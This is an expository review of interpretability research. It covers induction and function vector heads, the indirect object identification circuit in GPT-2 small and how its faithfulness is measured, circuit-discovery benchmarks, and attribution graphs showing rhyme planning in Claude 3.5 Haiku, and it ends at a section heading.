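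### Function vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two groups described a different mechanism for few-shot learning. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task of giving the opposite. Adding this "function vector" to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a^t$ over intact prompts for task $t$, and measured how much this helped:

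$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the right answer. They used 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test them, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score could therefore also remove function vector heads, and earlier ablation studies had not controlled for this.

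Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1% to 20% of heads by induction score, replacing each head's output with its average. To exclude heads that were both induction heads and function vector heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa when ablating function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

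In models with at least 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads damaged the token-loss gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the two meanings of in-context learning refer to different abilities, and that this explains most of the conflict with earlier work. Their description of the earlier study as one of small attention-only models is too narrow, although its ablations did cover only small models.

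The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Still, this advantage can't explain why removing the induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

Induction heads may nevertheless have mattered earlier in training. In the Pythia models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores, but none of the induction heads started out as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism may help the model learn the more complex one. Ablating the finished model can't test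 this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows only what the model needs at that checkpoint.

### Tests since the correction

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three new models of the 3-billion-parameter class. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss gap. But the relative importance of the two kinds of head depended on the architecture. One model was trained by repeatedly duplicating layers, and another applied the same block of layers twice. Removing larger shares of the induction heads harmed these two models more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the model with duplicated layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended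 from two early heads.

Induction heads also remain important for tasks that consist largely of copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing induction heads impaired models' ability to repeat a list in order more than removing random heads did. The models learned this task from examples in the prompt, so few-shot learning of a copying task can depend on induction heads.

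Even copying depends on more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head reduced copying in small open models, but removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it about as much or more. In the 70-million-parameter model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still did better than chance, so it probably had some other way to predict the sequences.

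*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) intervened during training. It traced heads back to training data and used this to suppress or promote the formation of induction heads. Suppressing them weakened in-context learning, and promoting them strengthened it. This is better causal evidence than timing alone, but the experiments measured in-context learning with the token-loss measure, so they don't settle whether few-shot learning needs induction heads to form first.

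*What Survives the Reset* (2026) transplanted the induction circuit from a trained model into one with random weights. After 10 million words of main training, models that had first gone through a preliminary round of training on natural language had 45% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than models that started from random weights. After 300 million words, their perplexity was only 1% lower. Transplanting the induction circuit alone recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. The circuit is therefore useful without the rest of the trained model, but models that start from random weights soon catch up by learning what they need from the data.

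### How training produces induction heads

The circuit is simple enough for mathematicians to study how it forms. In 2023 Bietti and others showed that, in a simplified setting, an induction head can emerge after three steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. In 2024 Sanford and others proved that a one-layer transformer can't do the induction task unless it is exponentially wider than a two-layer one, which supports what Elhage and colleagues had observed. Sawant and Krejčí report that Singh and others separated the formation of induction heads into three sub-circuits by freezing, or "clamping", chosen activations during training.

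*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified two-layer transformer with no MLPs. The input is a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The network must output that item's label.

If each vector has $D$ entries, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. The researchers proved that training nevertheless confines the weights to 19 dimensions, whatever the size of $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. In experiments, only three of the 19 parameters became large, and they corresponded to the parts of an induction head:

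- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier copy.
- $\gamma$ outputs the label found there.

The main theorem concerns training with only these three parameters, all starting at zero and changing continuously down the slope of the loss. It also assumes that the vectors for items, labels and positions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that the question always concerns the last pair. If $T_\alpha$, $T_\beta$ and $T_\gamma$ are the times at which the parameters first reach ½, then

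$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2).$$

$\Theta$ means that, for large $N$, the time stays within constant factors of the expression in brackets. The complete induction head therefore takes time of order $N^2$ to form, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time.

The output step forms first and the first-layer step last. Before any attention has formed, the network outputs an average of everything in the list. The right label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, which is enough for $\gamma$ to start growing. The signal for $\beta$ is weaker, of order $1/N^2$, because it also depends on what the untrained first layer passes on. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, sharpening the first layer lowers the loss substantially, and $\alpha$ follows quickly.

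Language models learn from less tidy data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when their induction heads start to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

$U$ is the number of weight updates, $B$ is the number of texts per update, and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts per update and 1,024 tokens per text, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed times in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

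The formula and the theorem seem to disagree, because longer texts reduce the number of updates needed in the formula, while longer lists increase the time in the theorem. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer text makes the right token harder to find, as in the theorem, but also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs. The last two effects seem to outweigh the first in ordinary language training. A theorem about a small artificial task can therefore describe a real effect and still give the wrong overall prediction for a language model.

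Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often the data gave a model a chance to use induction, and how reliably B followed A a second time. When 10% of tokens offered such a chance, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. Reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency.

### Where the theory went beyond the case

A study of behaviour alone could have found the sudden improvement in predicting later tokens, and that one-layer models lack it. But it would have given no reason to expect that mixing neighbouring keys would produce the improvement in one-layer models. The idea for that experiment came from the circuit, which also gave theorists three specific steps to analyse. A study of individual heads later corrected the theory by showing that different heads support the two kinds of in-context learning.

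The theory's main weakness was its measure of behaviour. Olsson and colleagues distinguished few-shot learning from the token-loss gap, but assumed that the two were correlated on average. Their own data gave some reason to doubt this. After the abrupt improvement, the gap was about 0.4 nats in models of almost every size, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which a comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens can't detect. The researchers reported this as an unexplained curiosity.

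They also called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", but others soon dropped much of that caution. A month after publication, Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings carried over to full-scale models. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says that induction heads "are believed to be critical" for in-context learning. In November 2025, nine months after Yin and Steinhardt's correction, Muşat and colleagues still cited the 2022 study as tracing most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads. Their theorem doesn't depend on that claim, because their task requires only an induction head.

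## How well has the indirect object identification circuit held up?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the most studied circuit in a language model, in which induction heads play an unexpected role. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Later studies have mostly confirmed that the heads it identified matter. They have cast more doubt on its account of how those heads tell the two names apart, and on the score that made the circuit look nearly complete.

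Wang and colleagues built their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, with the names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. A simple procedure could solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

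The researchers proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the next position, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
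| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

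### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it can't show whether the head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
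2. Run the original sentence again with the head's output taken from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original values, and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what the receiver gets, and measure the logit difference.

Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final logits caused the largest drops. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed name vectors through the heads' output weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

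Next, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver, since a head's query determines what it looks for. This led them to the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads might be passing on the name "John" itself or the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences in which the names, their positions or both had changed. The results were close to

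$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name, and is 0 if the name is unrelated. With the correct name but a reversed position, the formula gives −1.32 and the model gave −0.99, so it now preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than the name.

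The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues found these heads by patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read. An induction head normally copies the token it attends to, but here later heads use its output as a pointer to an earlier place in the sentence. The researchers did not work out how the induction head produces this pointer, and said they ran out of time for some checks of the weights.

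### The study's own tests

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on the three criteria they had proposed: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it reached 87% of the model's performance. For minimality, they found that removing each head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's in some situation.

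The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But when the researchers searched step by step for sets whose removal would affect the two most differently, they found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually included heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

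A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup heads and at most six others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but simpler tests easily showed that it was incomplete.

The study also left the MLPs running. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLPs contribute.

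### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers to check that they had not missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to promote the right name, and the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit. Four of these normally behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one of them normally attends to the subject and lowers its logit.

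Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. These heads show how ablation can miss an important head.

### Heads that work against the answer

The two negative name movers were just as surprising, because they consistently lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the stronger of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John.

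They found that head 10.7 suppresses words that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers are about to repeat "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary", even though it is the right answer. On ordinary text, however, the head reduces the model's average loss.

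McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this explanation in the weights. When the query was a prediction of a single token, the head's best match was that same token for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be how far this moved the model's predictions on average, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ how far they moved when the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average. The share of the effect explained is

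$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is unusually strong evidence about a language model component because it covers ordinary text rather than one narrow task. However, the figure depends on how strictly the researchers define copy suppression. Their test let the head use all the information in its query to decide how much to attend to each of the words the model was most likely to repeat. When they restricted the query to the predicted tokens themselves, they recovered less of the effect.

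Copy suppression also explains part of the model's resistance to ablation. Removing the name movers leaves less copying to suppress, so the negative heads stop pushing "Mary" down. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery on this task to the two negative heads. Backup heads work differently, normally attending less to a name when the name movers copy it and more once the name movers are gone. The researchers could not fully explain what controls this shift in attention.

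"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" found some support for the hedging idea, because head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. But it left open whether the head forms for that reason or to correct careless copying by earlier layers. It also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this kind of repair.

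The label "negative name mover" described what these heads do on one set of sentences. Studying one of them on general text showed that its behaviour had little to do with names.

### What does 87% measure?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing activations with those from a single other sentence rather than an average.

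The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

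These averages also hide large differences between sentences. Scores were consistently higher when the subject came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can look faithful on average without matching the model on many sentences, because overshoots on some can cancel undershoots on others.

The two methods test different things, and Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one is right. Setting a head's output to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. The 87% figure applies only to this narrower test, and researchers can't compare it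 with a score for another circuit unless both studies used the same ablation.

### Sentences that should break the circuit

If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, although the researchers admitted that someone could have thought of the sentences without knowing the circuit.

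The prediction was only partly right, because the model still chose "Mary" most of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on such sentences and found that it did better than the full model. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
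|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit's success was an artefact of the test. The original sentences repeated only the subject, so the circuit includes the paths that detect repetition at the second "John" but not those that detect it at a second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, and the remaining heads always suppress "John". In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

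Nainani and colleagues then repeated the search by path patching and found the same 26 heads. They had to add only 10 connections to the original 110 when the right name appeared twice, and 20 when it appeared three times. The extended circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, seems to help the model choose between two repeated names, because it attends mainly to whichever appeared first. The study supports the original list of heads but corrects the simple explanation that the model discards every repeated name.

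### Does the circuit explain the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small occasionally predicts the subject in ordinary test sentences, and a complete explanation should account for these errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 of them from 100,000 sentences. With the ablated heads set to average values, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. The circuit gave the right answer on the other 85%. This problem is not apparent from the circuit's overall faithfulness, which was 96% by their measure.

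Errors tend to occur when the choice between answers is close, and small inaccuracies in a circuit can easily change the outcome in those cases. But Zhang and colleagues still found some gap when they compared errors with correct answers that were equally close.

They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of errors.

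Many of the errors involved the object being given, which the simple procedure of finding and discarding repeated names doesn't use. In a sentence about a bone, for example, the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". This kind of change restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. The object influences the S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers less effectively, though Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters.

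The larger circuit is far less tidy than the original. It gained agreement with the model on those 137 errors but lost it on 106 correct answers, so on ordinary sentences it is hardly closer to the model overall. It is mainly useful for showing that researchers can trace the causes of the errors.

### One task, several mechanisms

Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders of the names, assuming that the model handles both the same way. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) examined the task with features from sparse autoencoders. Its results agreed closely with Wang and colleagues' account, but showed subtle differences in how the model handles the two orders.

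In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For every attention head, they looked for the smallest set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head attending where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names.

The two groups shared many signals, but name mover head 9.9 received very different ones in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the grouping. In Pythia-160M,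 the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead.

Wang and colleagues' list of heads can accommodate this, since the same head can do the same job with different inputs. More generally, a single circuit for a task may combine mechanisms that the model never uses together. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrated this problem by mixing examples of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, where 1 would match the model. A single circuit from the mixed examples scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Although 70% of its connections came from just one of the two separate circuits, someone who saw only these scores could have taken it for one mechanism.

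Rai and colleagues then varied the indirect-object task, for instance by adding a third person, using passive sentences, or replacing names with letters. They used an automated method to find a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. Of 21 pairs across three models, both circuits worked on each other's sentences in only 3, just one did in 14, and neither did in 4. Failure in both directions is good evidence of different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other, as would happen if harder sentences need extra steps.

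Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the examples before looking for a circuit. A program scores how much each connection contributes to each example, groups examples with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. Across all the tasks they studied, there were seven pairs of versions in which neither version's circuit had transferred to the other. The program largely separated the versions in all seven pairs. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different versions in four pairs, compared with two when examples were grouped at random. For the other three pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method can suggest clear differences but is unreliable for subtle ones.

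### The circuit as an answer key

Finding the circuit by hand took so much work that researchers soon tried to automate the search. ACDC, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time. If $C$ is the circuit so far and $e$ the next connection, ACDC removes $e$ for good when

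$$D(M, C \setminus e) - D(M, C) < \tau.$$

$D$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from those of the full model $M$, and a higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

The developers tested the program by comparing its results with circuits that people had already found, including the one for indirect object identification. They concluded that it recovers most of the circuit behind a behaviour. Others adopted the same kind of test, and a handful of circuits found by hand in small models became a standard benchmark. Franco and colleagues, whose study showed how much the indirect object circuit varies between sentences, also checked their tool against published circuits.

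An incomplete answer key penalises tools for correct findings. If a model uses 12 heads for a task but the key lists only 8, a tool that finds all 12 appears to make four mistakes, while a tool that finds only the listed 8 gets full marks. This could easily happen with the indirect-object circuit. Some of the missing errors that Zhang and colleagues restored depended on heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which are not among the circuit's 26 heads.

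*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) treats Wang and colleagues' circuit as the "ground truth" for a new discovery tool. In the paper's tests, the logit difference was 3.55 for the full model, 3.62 for the tool's circuit and 4.11 for the published circuit. The tool's circuit was thus much closer to the model on this measure, but any head on which it differed from the published circuit would still count as an error.

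The circuit may also be a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because the published answer is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recites the circuit's main classes of attention heads and several head numbers as results from the literature. GPT-5's answer wrongly credits the study to Anthropic, when most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

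### Models with built-in circuits

One way to avoid these problems is to test tools on models with built-in circuits, such as the tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr makes from short programs. Even then, the right circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues describe a Tracr model that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing.

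ACDC's developers had included this connection in their answer key, although the tools they tested used replacement values from other inputs and so could not be expected to keep it. As a result, all three tools seemed to recover the circuit imperfectly. Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the key and made all the tools ablate connections rather than whole components. Every tool then recovered the circuit perfectly on both Tracr models they tried.

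The benchmark Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built to compare interpretability methods mostly does without an answer key. It includes the indirect-object task, but for trained language models it scores a discovery tool by how its circuits perform at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

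$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk.$$

A higher CPR means that the tool finds components that help with the task, while a lower CMD means that its circuits behave more like the full model. A tool therefore gets a worse CMD if it leaves out negative heads and its circuit outperforms the model as a result. Mueller and colleagues separate the two metrics because earlier studies had often used "faithfulness" for both.

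A circuit can score well on these measures even if it merges two mechanisms or fails to reproduce some of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on some of the benchmark's science questions. A circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections matched 80% of the model's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

Mueller and colleagues also wanted a case where the circuit was known, so they trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had designed. They followed the approach of InterpBench, an earlier collection of models trained to contain chosen circuits. Knowing the circuit let them measure how well a tool ranks the circuit's connections above the others. Because its weights come from training, such a model should be more realistic than one compiled by Tracr.

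Researchers who build a circuit into a model to test interpretability tools still have to decide in advance what the circuit will be. Nobody would have thought to build in backup heads or copy suppression before Wang and colleagues came across them in GPT-2 small. A tool that does well on built-in circuits may therefore miss mechanisms that no one has described yet.

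## What can case studies show about large language models?

GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the corresponding letter. Smaller models can't do this. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the full model chose it 68% of the time.

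The techniques for finding components scaled well to Chinchilla. The model has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, and 45 of them supplied 80% of the total direct push towards the correct answer's letter. Patching in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer mostly switched the model to that question's letter. The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

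Working out what these heads respond to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that they respond to "the Nth item in the list". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, then changed the answer labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the compressed heads had only a third to a half of their usual effect. With numbers, they seemed to have no effect, though Chinchilla did badly on those questions anyway. So the heads represent something like position in a list, but part of what they represent is specific to the letters A to D.

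Whole heads and MLP layers are also coarse units, since each does many unrelated things. Anthropic's attribution graphs use features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

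### How to compute an attribution graph

The researchers start by training a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations at one point in a model. A transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output by way of a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

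$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

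Replacing every MLP with these estimates gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. The researchers tested replacements for a smaller model with 18 layers, using a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of these prompts.

To study one prompt, they therefore correct the copy. They add an error term at every layer and position (the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate), and they reuse the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

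With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. An earlier feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error terms have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there.

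Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute size of each edge and scale the edges so that those entering any node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, if an output gets 60% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 50% of its own from another, the second feature has a 30% influence on the output through the first. Keeping only the most influential nodes usually shrinks the graph about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then read the remaining graph, label the features, and group similar ones by hand.

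A finished graph describes the stand-in, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. To test them, researchers change features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. One layer after a change, the stand-in's response resembled the original's, but the two became less similar over further layers.

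These tests are fairly lenient. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. Some checks can't fail, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to effects on what the model writes.

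### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

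When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". They tried suppressing the features for both candidate words and adding a feature for "green" at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed that part of the line too.

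To see whether this was peculiar to one couplet, the researchers took 25 random poems and inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". (One line in their list of successes, after they had inserted "rabbit", ends in "hare".)

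This is good evidence that Haiku will write towards a word that researchers insert at the line break. It is less certain how often Haiku chooses a word there itself, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

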